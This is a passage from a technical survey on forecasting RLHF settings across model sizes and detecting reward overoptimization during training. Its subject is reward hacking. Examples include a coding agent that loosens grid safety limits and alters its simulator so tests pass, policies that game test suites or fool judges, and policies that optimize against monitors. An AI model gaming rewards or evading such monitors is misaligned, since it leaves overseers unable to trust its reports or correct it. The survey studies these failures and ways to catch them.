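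These forecasts extrapolate only over compute. Each model needed its own pilot, and Scout's pilot used more than a third as much compute as the forecast run. The curve for the 8-billion-parameter model could not have replaced that pilot, since Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues list laws that cover model size as future work.

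A pilot that is too short also can't separate the ceiling A from the midpoint C_mid. When C is far below C_mid, the formula gives a gain of about (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B, so early data can determine only a combination of A and C_mid. A low ceiling with a small C_mid then fits the data about as well as a high ceiling with a large C_mid.

Small batches did better at small compute budgets, but large batches overtook them later, so the best setting changed with the length of the run even though the model stayed the same. Khatri and colleagues handle this by fitting a curve for each option and comparing the curves at large compute, instead of choosing whichever option leads in the pilot. A developer could treat λ the same way, at least along the compute axis.

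The formula cannot show when to stop training, though, because with A above R₀ and B positive, the curve only rises and has no peak. That is reasonable for verified maths answers, where the reward and the goal nearly coincide, but a developer who fitted the formula to proxy reward in preference training would get a forecast of steady improvement even during overoptimization. Even in the maths runs, the small-batch policies stalled early on separate benchmarks while their pass rate on held-out training prompts kept improving.

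*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a straight line, in which performance rises by a constant amount each time compute doubles. The researchers fitted both to two runs of a Qwen3 model up to step 200, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Up to step 200, both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation on average. After that, the run trained on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on maths and code levelled off, so the line increasingly overpredicted its performance. Forecasts held up well on maths benchmarks but were much less reliable on coding and planning, and they were better for the average of the benchmarks than for any single one.

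The paper's theoretical model explains why both curves fit. In the model, reinforcement learning shifts probability towards reasoning strategies that work, and either formula approximates that shift over a short enough stretch of training. The error grows with the square of the change in the probability of a working strategy, and stays below 1% while that change is under about 30 percentage points. Either formula should therefore fit the early part of a run almost perfectly, so such a fit is no reason to trust the formula later in the run.

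The same paper describes other work from 2026, including a study that fits maths performance to model size, data and compute together and reports that its law extrapolates. That study also tested on held-out data of the same kind as its training data.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) comes closest to forecasting a setting. It fits laws for the best hyperparameters, as well as for model size, data size and performance, as functions of total training compute, and checks each kind of law against larger experiments. However, it covers reinforcement learning in general, and it argues that no scaling law exists for arbitrary environments. Anyone fitting a law for λ would have to show that each reward model and kind of prompt is one of the predictable cases.

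### Error bars on published forecasts

Most of these forecasts come without an uncertainty interval. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that a single number is too risky a basis for deciding whether to spend more compute, a decision people use scaling laws to make. Outside reinforcement learning, some work measures the forecast error or gives a range.

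*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy for pretrained models that used up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. It fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance because lower scores were noisy. Its forecasts therefore cover abilities that the small models already show. *M3* (2026), which describes a model of financial market data, fitted a law to models of up to 366 million parameters and predicted the loss of a model with 1.27 billion.

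| Study | Fitted on | Predicted | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | best-of-n to 6 nats | 10 nats | gold reward | close on a plot |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8B | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 | maths pass rate | close on a plot |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 | maths pass rate | close on a plot |
| *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* | 200 steps | 350 steps | benchmark scores | good for maths, erratic for code and planning |
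| *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations | up to 6.7 times more | benchmark accuracy | average error under 3 points |
| *M3* | up to 366 million parameters | 1.27 billion | loss | average error 0.5%, worst 1.1% |

None of these quantities measures safety. The closest is the gold reward, a reward model's general preference score. The forecasts also extend at most about seven times beyond their data in compute or parameters, while going from a 1-billion-parameter pilot to a 100-billion-parameter model is a 100-fold increase.

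An accurate loss forecast is also weaker evidence for a fitted law than it seems. One fitted exponent in *M3* was 0.38, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.49, yet the predicted loss was within about 1% of the true value because loss changes little with the exponent. The best KL budget is much more sensitive to such errors. In the worked example, a 27% error in β at 10 billion parameters would move it from 41 nats to either 12 or about 340. *M3* also states that its intervals assume the formula is correct and leave out run-to-run variation, since each configuration was run once.

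*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a forecast for a more capable policy trained with a different recipe. It combines results from two public leaderboards and gives 95% intervals for benchmark scores. To forecast the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model, for example, it fitted the data without the 70-billion Llama 3 base model or anything derived from it. Nearly all of its intervals contained the model's actual score. But the intervals for two of the harder benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, were wide, mostly because of real variation between models, so adding more models to the fit would do little to narrow them.

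All of those scores existed before anyone made the forecast. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also extrapolates learning curves that were already published, in its case for a video game agent. No such forecast exists for the gold reward of a policy whose recipe has changed. Because a policy might be able to manipulate the reward model, Gao and colleagues "advise caution when using these results for extrapolation".

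### A test that could fail

A sound way to test a law for an alignment setting is to fit the law on smaller models, record its prediction for the largest model, then measure that model and report the error. Nobody appears to have published such a test for λ, a KL budget or a refusal cutoff.

The developer in the worked example could first test the extrapolation on existing data. Fitting a line to the four reward models other than the 1-billion one gives β = 0.394 at 1 billion, compared with a measured value of 0.404. The forecast budget is 21.7 nats and the measured one is 19.1, an error of 13%. This test extrapolates by only half an order of magnitude, so the error at 10 billion could easily be larger. Repeating each pilot with several random seeds would show how much of the error is noise.

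Before the large run, the developer records the formula, the forecast of 41 nats and the interval from 26 to 72. The record should also include the forecast from reusing the 1-billion model's budget, because the pilot runs are justified only if the fitted law predicts better than that. The policy, the preference data and the optimizer stay the same, since a change in any of them would make the result hard to interpret.

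The large run has to go well past the forecast peak to show where the actual peak is. Without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so running to 100 nats takes about 56% more steps than stopping at the forecast of 41. The developer can save the policy at 41 nats and deploy it if the forecast proves accurate.

The developer should report the forecast error in both nats and gold reward. If the peak is at 60 nats, the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, but using it would have lost under 2% of the gain, while the copied budget would have lost 10%. If the setting is there for safety, the developer also has to measure the behaviour it is meant to prevent, such as the share of harmful answers on adversarial prompts, at several points during the run. Average gold reward could peak at the predicted point even though harmful answers had been increasing since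 26 nats.

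## Abrupt changes, and catching them during a run

A fitted law can forecast the right setting for a large policy only if that policy follows the same law as the pilots. If α or β drifts with size, the developer can refit them. If the larger policy switches to a strategy that none of the pilots used, refitting doesn't help because the curve changes shape. Experiments and proofs suggest several ways this could happen, and developers have a few methods for detecting it during training.

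### Sudden falls in small control agents

The clearest experimental evidence comes from agents in simulated environments. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to drive some of the cars on a highway, set social distancing rules during an epidemic, play the Atari game Riverraid, or give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine proxy rewards with known flaws and kept the true reward for evaluation. They then varied the size of the policy network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

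| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as the policy grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no fall |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for lane changes | sudden fall |
| Traffic | average speed in place of commute time | sudden fall |
| Traffic | speed measured only near a merge | sudden fall |
| Epidemic | too little weight on health | no fall |
| Epidemic | political cost left out | sudden fall |
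| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | no fall |
| Riverraid | a penalty for shooting | no fall |
| Insulin | health risk in place of cost | gradual fall |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, in four of those cases suddenly at a particular size. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions. In the traffic task that rewarded average speed, small policies merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger policies stopped their car on the ramp, so the many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the average commute became longer because the stopped car never got anywhere.

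Pan and colleagues also raised capability in three other ways, each in one environment. In Riverraid, more training steps first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though a larger policy trained on the same proxy had done no harm. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In the epidemic task, better information from more random testing had a similar but smaller effect. A developer watching only the proxy reward would not have noticed the drop in true reward in the last two cases.

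Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in all but one of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, although the correlation was weaker for trained policies than for policies early in training. A reward model that agrees well with human judges before the run can therefore still lead to a sudden fall in true reward.

These agents are very different from language models. Some of the networks had a single hidden layer of four units. They started from random weights, with no pretraining and no reference policy to stay close to, and the researchers built the flaws into the rewards. The experiments show that a sudden fall is possible and that results at smaller sizes may give no warning of it. They can't show how often language models would have such a fall, or at what size.

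The nearest parallel is Beigi and colleagues' coding models, which learned to fool a test suite. Among Yao and colleagues' image-and-text models, the larger ones hacked their reward less. In both experiments, the largest model was about 20 times the size of the smallest, a far narrower range than in the control tasks, so they could easily have missed a transition.

### When a KL limit fails

A KL limit can also fail because of the reward model's errors. As with best-of-n, this depends on how rare very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A bell curve is light-tailed because this chance falls much faster.

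Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as low as you like. Such a policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time, but about once in t responses it gives one that scores t or more. This adds about one point to the average. If P(t) is the chance that the reference policy gives such a response, the cost is roughly

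$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{1/t}{P(t)}$$

The table gives this cost for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and for a heavy-tailed distribution in which P(t) is 1/t³.

| Score t | How often | Cost with a bell curve (nats) | Cost with a heavy tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | once in 10 | 5.1 | 0.46 |
| 100 | once in 100 | 50 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | once in 1,000 | 500 | 0.014 |

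When rewards follow a bell curve, raising the average through rare extreme responses takes a very large KL divergence from the reference policy. Shifting the whole curve up by one point takes only 0.5 nats, so optimization favours making every response score a little better. When the rewards have a heavy tail, raising the average through an occasional absurd response takes less divergence, and the amount needed falls as the response gets more extreme. At λ = 0.05, the penalty on the last policy in the table would be 0.0007 points. Its other responses are no better than the reference policy's, so its average gold reward is no higher.

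More encouragingly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the gold reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then the gold reward at the optimum grows without limit as λ falls towards zero. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and warn that weaker conditions that look sufficient often aren't.

They then measured the scores of two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly like a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could mean a heavy tail.

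Samples of this size reveal little about responses that turn up once in a million, which an optimizer may still find. The researchers therefore also searched directly for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama 2 7B-chat by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. This is good evidence that exploiting such sequences would not be worthwhile with Starling. The result doesn't carry over to other reward models, so a developer who switches has to repeat the measurement.

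Even with heavy tails, training might not find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, which could still improve the gold reward. They are more worried about a hard KL cap or a controller that holds KL at a target. In their toy model, a policy can adjust how often it hacks, how extreme the hacks are, and the quality of its other responses. With KL fixed, the policy makes its hacks more extreme and offsets the added KL by hacking less often or lowering quality. Once the hacks are extreme enough, lowering quality reduces the reward much less than hacking less often does.

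A KL target makes λ less sensitive to reward scale but therefore doesn't protect against this problem, whereas capping the reward does. If no response can score more than 5 points above average, a response given once in 1,000 adds at most 0.005 points to the average reward. But the cap is another setting in the units of a particular reward model, and a cap that is too low also stops the policy from learning what makes the best responses good.

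### Policies that manipulate the reward model

The overoptimization law describes a policy that drifts into the reward model's errors without aiming for them. Gao and colleagues distinguish this from what they call the adversarial case, in which the policy actively manipulates the reward model. They thought their GPT-3 policies were too weak to do this but that later systems might be able to, and they suggested that the change could come as a phase transition.

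If it did, the size of the reward model's errors would depend on what the policy could work out about the reward model. Two policies trained against the same reward model could then have very different values of β. The finding that policy size hardly affects the peak came from policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and it would not be a guide in that case.

Wang and colleagues sort known exploits into four levels and expect policies to move up them as they become more capable:

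- Surface features, such as length, flattery and formatting.
- Shortcuts behind an acceptable answer, such as invented reasoning.
- Weaknesses of the judge, such as its known biases.
- The surroundings of the task, such as test files, logs and tools.

The expected order is part of their hypothesis, and a policy could skip a level. If the order is roughly right, pilots on small policies mostly measure exploits from the first two levels. A curve fitted to the drop in gold reward from padding doesn't predict what happens when a policy learns to rewrite its tests.

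Manipulation could affect the gold standard too. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to match what they intended. For example, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. If a policy fooled the gold judge in this way, the gold reward would keep rising, and a developer would find no peak however finely they measured the curve.

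### A fixed proxy and a more capable agent

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue more generally that capability turns a useful proxy into a harmful one. A designer fixes a proxy reward in advance. An agent then learns how its environment works and chooses whatever policy earns the most proxy reward. The reward depends only on outcomes, not on the agent's methods.

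Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others that know nothing about the designer's preferences. An untrained agent acts at random and is useless but mostly harmless. A robot, for example, might fall over and stay there. A highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal can do enormous damage. They set a safety threshold between the performance of these two agents and count any performance below it as a catastrophe.

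Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that the proxy must contain for the agent to stay above the threshold:

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{a}\left[s\,\log_2\frac{s}{u} + (1-s)\,\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-u}\right]$$

Here s is the safety threshold, and u is slightly above the average true reward a capable agent earns by pursuing an arbitrary goal. The quantity a is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about one specified outcome, where that outcome is the easiest to achieve.

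If s is 0.5 and u is 0.01, the bracketed term is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A human choice between two given responses provides at most one bit, so 100,000 comparisons would not be nearly enough. Marklund and colleagues think realistic numbers are much larger, because describing a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes.

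Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The proxy rewards reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits and then alters the simulator to keep the tests passing.

The theorem depends on two strong assumptions. Learning the true reward of one outcome must reveal nothing about any other, and which outcomes the agent can reach must be unrelated to how good they are. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the first assumption by grouping similar outcomes that share a reward and replacing the single outcome in a with the group. They argue that a would still be tiny, using a special case in which all outcomes in a group are reachable in exactly the same environments.

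That special case is the weak point, because a group such as "the grid keeps running safely" could be broad enough that a capable agent can nearly always reach something in it. Then a would be close to 1, and the requirement in the example would drop to a few bits. Reward models generalized to held-out prompts in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, but nobody knows how well they would generalize to the unusual outcomes that only a very capable agent can produce.

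Marklund and colleagues' other main result, Goldilocks' Law, is that however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy optimized to a limited degree does better than acting at random, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are better than others. The optimum under limited optimization has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient λ, where the optimization pressure equals 1/λ. The law is only an existence result, so it doesn't show that a developer's own proxy would help, or which λ to choose.

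Marklund and colleagues don't predict a jump either. In their finite model, the true reward changes continuously as optimization pressure rises, although it could change steeply. The harm they describe also applies to an agent that keeps optimizing a proxy, whereas language models usually have fixed parameters after release. They leave the question of when systems with fixed parameters are safe to future work.

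### Sudden gains and gradual ones

Pan and colleagues conclude from their phase transitions that extrapolating trends "is not enough to ensure the safety of ML systems", and that researchers should expect surprises. A developer might choose λ, a KL budget and a refusal cutoff on a series of models, then train one with an ability that none of the others had. If that ability lets the new model use an exploit that the earlier ones couldn't, settings that were right for the earlier models could all fail at once, and the first evidence would come from the most expensive run.

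The reply is that capability grows gradually enough for developers to retune as they go, so a setting only has to work until the next model. Pan and colleagues' own results partly support this view, since five of the nine proxies never produced a sudden fall. They also tested such a wide range of model sizes that a drop that looks sudden on their plots might take several generations of language models.

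Retuning works only if the developer measures gold reward at each step and the steps are shorter than the transition. Even then, it can miss abilities that a policy gains during a run, when the settings are normally fixed. For example, the coding policy of Beigi and colleagues learned to game its tests partway through one run.

Smooth growth in skill can also produce a sudden exploit. Suppose an exploit takes 20 correct actions in a row, and a training run samples a million responses. If the policy gets each action right 40% of the time, the run should produce about 0.01 successes, compared with about one at 50% and 37 at 60%. Once a success is sampled and rewarded, reinforcement learning makes it more common. A modest improvement in each action therefore takes the policy from almost never finding the exploit to almost certainly finding it. Someone who measured only gold reward would see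 a jump, even though tests of the individual actions would show steady progress.

Researchers could distinguish the two views by training a series of policies, each twice the size of the last, with the same data, reward model and optimizer. Before training each one, they would use the smaller policies to forecast its best KL budget or λ. If gains are gradual, the forecast errors should stay close to the variation between repeated runs. If gains are sudden, the errors should be small for several sizes and then very large at one. Several runs on either side of that size would show whether the break is real.

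Tests of the component skills would show whether there had been any warning of an abrupt change. A single clear break in such a series could refute the view that change is gradual, but a series without one could never fully confirm it, because the next model might still show a jump.

### Comparing a run with a trusted policy

Developers can prepare for a sudden change without settling that dispute. They can try to detect the change during the run and stop the run if they find it. Pan and colleagues propose treating this as anomaly detection. A developer measures how differently the new policy acts from a trusted policy in the same situations. A trusted policy is one whose behaviour people have checked and found acceptable.

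They tested three detectors on collections of 10 to 23 policies from the traffic and epidemic tasks. Two averaged the distance between the two policies' action probabilities over a run, each with a different distance measure. The third used the range of that distance (its largest value minus its smallest). The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad policy above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give 50%.

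| Task | Average Jensen–Shannon distance | Average Hellinger distance | Range of Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merge, speed measured in one place | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 45% | 60% | 88% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The scores are also noisy. The first task had seven bad policies and three good ones, which makes only 21 pairs, so a single pair moves the score by almost five points.

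For a language model, the obvious trusted policy is the reference policy, and KL divergence already measures distance from it. A KL budget is therefore a crude detector of this kind. It can miss an occasional extreme response because KL divergence is an average. On the epidemic task, the range did much better than the averages, perhaps because averaging dilutes a brief departure. A developer could monitor the largest log-ratios in a batch as well as their mean.

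### A second opinion on the reward

A more direct check is to score the policy's responses with a reward model that was not used to train it. The developer could split the preference data in half, train a reward model on each half, optimize the policy against one and track its score on the other. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out score stalls, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the reward model it was trained against. Under the law of Aouad and colleagues, halving 100,000 comparisons lowers the best achievable gain by only about 3%.

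Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) use a separate scorer in a similar way in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and follow instructions. An 8-billion-parameter model provided the gold reward for the smaller policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano provided it for the larger ones. In a summarization run with ordinary training, the gold reward peaked at around 100 nats and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

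This is a best case for a held-out scorer, because the gold models had labelled the proxies' training data, so their scores were correct by definition. A developer's second reward model would share much of its data, architecture and blind spots with the first. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their synthetic setup might not match reality.

Human labels are a safer check. Ono and colleagues tracked how often the proxy and the gold model ranked the policy's current responses the same way. With ordinary training, agreement fell towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing. A developer could estimate the proxy's agreement with people by asking them to compare 400 pairs of fresh responses. The standard error would be 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 60% from 50%, but the comparisons would be too expensive to repeat at every step.

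Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can be measured without labels. Each model scores the same response, and a wide spread in the scores suggests that the response is unlike the models' training data. Most work has used this signal in the training objective, subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. Ono and colleagues tried this with three reward models whose combined size was about that of the single model they replaced. The table shows how often the gold judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

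| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

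The ensemble was worse than a single reward model on every summarization run and better on both instruction runs, where ordinary training had left the policy worse than it started. Some of these results come from a single run. Larger ensemble members didn't help the 1-billion-parameter policy on summaries either. These results are much less encouraging than the 2023 result with 44-million-parameter reward models, where the gold reward hardly fell.

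Ono and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ensembles failed when every member rewarded the same misleading feature. The models then agree, so an alarm based on disagreement doesn't go off. For the same reason, the alarm could miss a policy that had learned to manipulate reward models in general.

### Signals inside the policy

The policy's activations may show that something has changed. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines energy loss as the sum of the absolute values of the activations entering the final layer minus the same sum for those leaving it, averaged over the tokens of a response. Energy loss rose steadily during reinforcement learning and was especially high for responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking.

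They found this pattern in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on both dialogue and summarization. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a higher energy loss lowers the upper limit on how much a response can depend on its prompt. This fits hacks such as padding and excessive caution, where the response depends less on the prompt. The proof gives less reason to expect energy loss to warn of a hack that depends closely on the prompt, such as code written to exploit a particular set of tests.

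Miao and colleagues mainly use the signal to change training, by subtracting from the reward a multiple η of the change in energy loss since training began. With Llama 3 8B on helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred this method to PPO with a KL penalty in 59% of comparisons, preferred the KL penalty in 11%, and rated the rest as ties. The responses with unusually high energy loss also disappeared.

Rewarding the policy for keeping energy loss steady makes that signal less useful as an alarm, because a steady reading no longer shows that nothing is wrong. Pan and colleagues similarly note that their detectors would have to withstand a policy that optimizes against them. It is safer to train against one signal and monitor another.

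Energy loss has the same problem with units as activation coefficients. It grows in proportion to the model's width if the typical activation stays the same size. The four models were nearly the same size, so the experiments don't test whether one η or one alarm level would suit a much wider model. Dividing by the reference policy's energy loss on the same prompts would remove the effect of width, though the right multiple might still change.

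### Updates that discount doubtful scores

Ono and colleagues' method changes how the policy learns from each response. In their version of GRPO, a response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so an error in the sign pushes the policy the wrong way.

They ask how far the reward model's final layer of weights would have to change before the sign flipped. If A is the advantage, h the vector of activations from which the reward model computes its score, and h̄ the group's average vector, the answer is

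$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h \rVert}$$

A small Δ means that the sign is fragile. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a cutoff. For example, if two responses both have an advantage of 1, but one is at a distance of 2 from the group average and the other at 20, their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first response keeps 80% of its advantage. The second gets a weight of −1, so the update makes it less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. A response far from the group average therefore needs a much larger advantage than one close to it before the update makes it more likely.

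On summaries, the method raised the gold win rate of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy from 21% to 60%, and of the 2.8-billion-parameter policy from 64% to 72%. It made almost no difference to the Qwen2.5 policies, which scored 66% against 67% at 1.5 billion parameters and 91% against 90% at 3 billion. It helped both sizes on instructions. Ono and colleagues attribute the larger gains at small sizes to weaker reward models, which lose accuracy sooner. Each reward model was the same size as its policy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reward model size from that of policy size.

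The method doesn't replace the KL penalty. At λ = 0.001, the gold reward of the 1-billion-parameter policy collapsed with or without the method. At 0.005 and 0.01, the method did better than ordinary training. For ordinary training, the team searched over λ only on the 1- and 1.5-billion-parameter policies, because the search took too much compute on the larger ones.

Ono and colleagues set ε at a chosen percentile of the values of Δ in each batch, which removes the problem of units. But the method then can't warn that the reward model has become less reliable, because at the 40th percentile it reverses the updates for 40% of responses in every batch, however reliable the reward model is at that point. Recording the values of Δ before this step might be useful, since a fall in their median would suggest that the policy was moving towards responses that the reward model scores less reliably.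 Even then, the policy could find a response that the reward model overrates by a large and robust margin, and Δ for that response would be high.

### Thresholds for the alarms

Every detector needs a level at which to act, and a level found on a small model may not suit a large one.

| Method | Sizes tested | Setting that has to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a trusted policy (Pan and colleagues) | small control networks | distance that triggers an alarm |
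| Penalty on ensemble disagreement (Ono and colleagues) | policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters | weight on disagreement, in reward units |
| Penalty on energy loss (Miao and colleagues) | policies of 7 to 8 billion | η |
| Sign-robust updates (Ono and colleagues) | policies of 1 to 3 billion, with one further test at 6.9 billion | percentile for ε, and λ |

Published scores can hide this problem. Pan and colleagues' ranking score needs no threshold, and their other measure uses whichever threshold gave the best result on the policies being tested. Neither measures how well a threshold chosen on small policies would work on larger ones. Ono and colleagues used the gold reward model's win rate to choose the settings for every method they compared, which a developer could do only with a trustworthy gold reward.

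Longer runs also produce more false alarms if they are checked more times. Suppose a developer checks a run 46 times, as often as Raychev and colleagues rated their Qwen3 policies, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, about 37% of healthy runs will trigger at least one. With four times as many checks and the same threshold, about 84% will. To limit false alarms to 5% of healthy runs with 46 checks, the developer needs a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per check. Estimating a rate that low takes thousands of checks on healthy runs, and few developers have that many at the model size they care about.

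An alarm that fires only after two or three bad checks in a row needs much less calibration, but it fires later. The delay is acceptable if the developer saves the policy at every check. When the alarm fires, they can have people compare responses from the last few saved policies, then restart from the best one with a new reward model or a higher λ. The thresholds then only need to catch the fall before the run ends.
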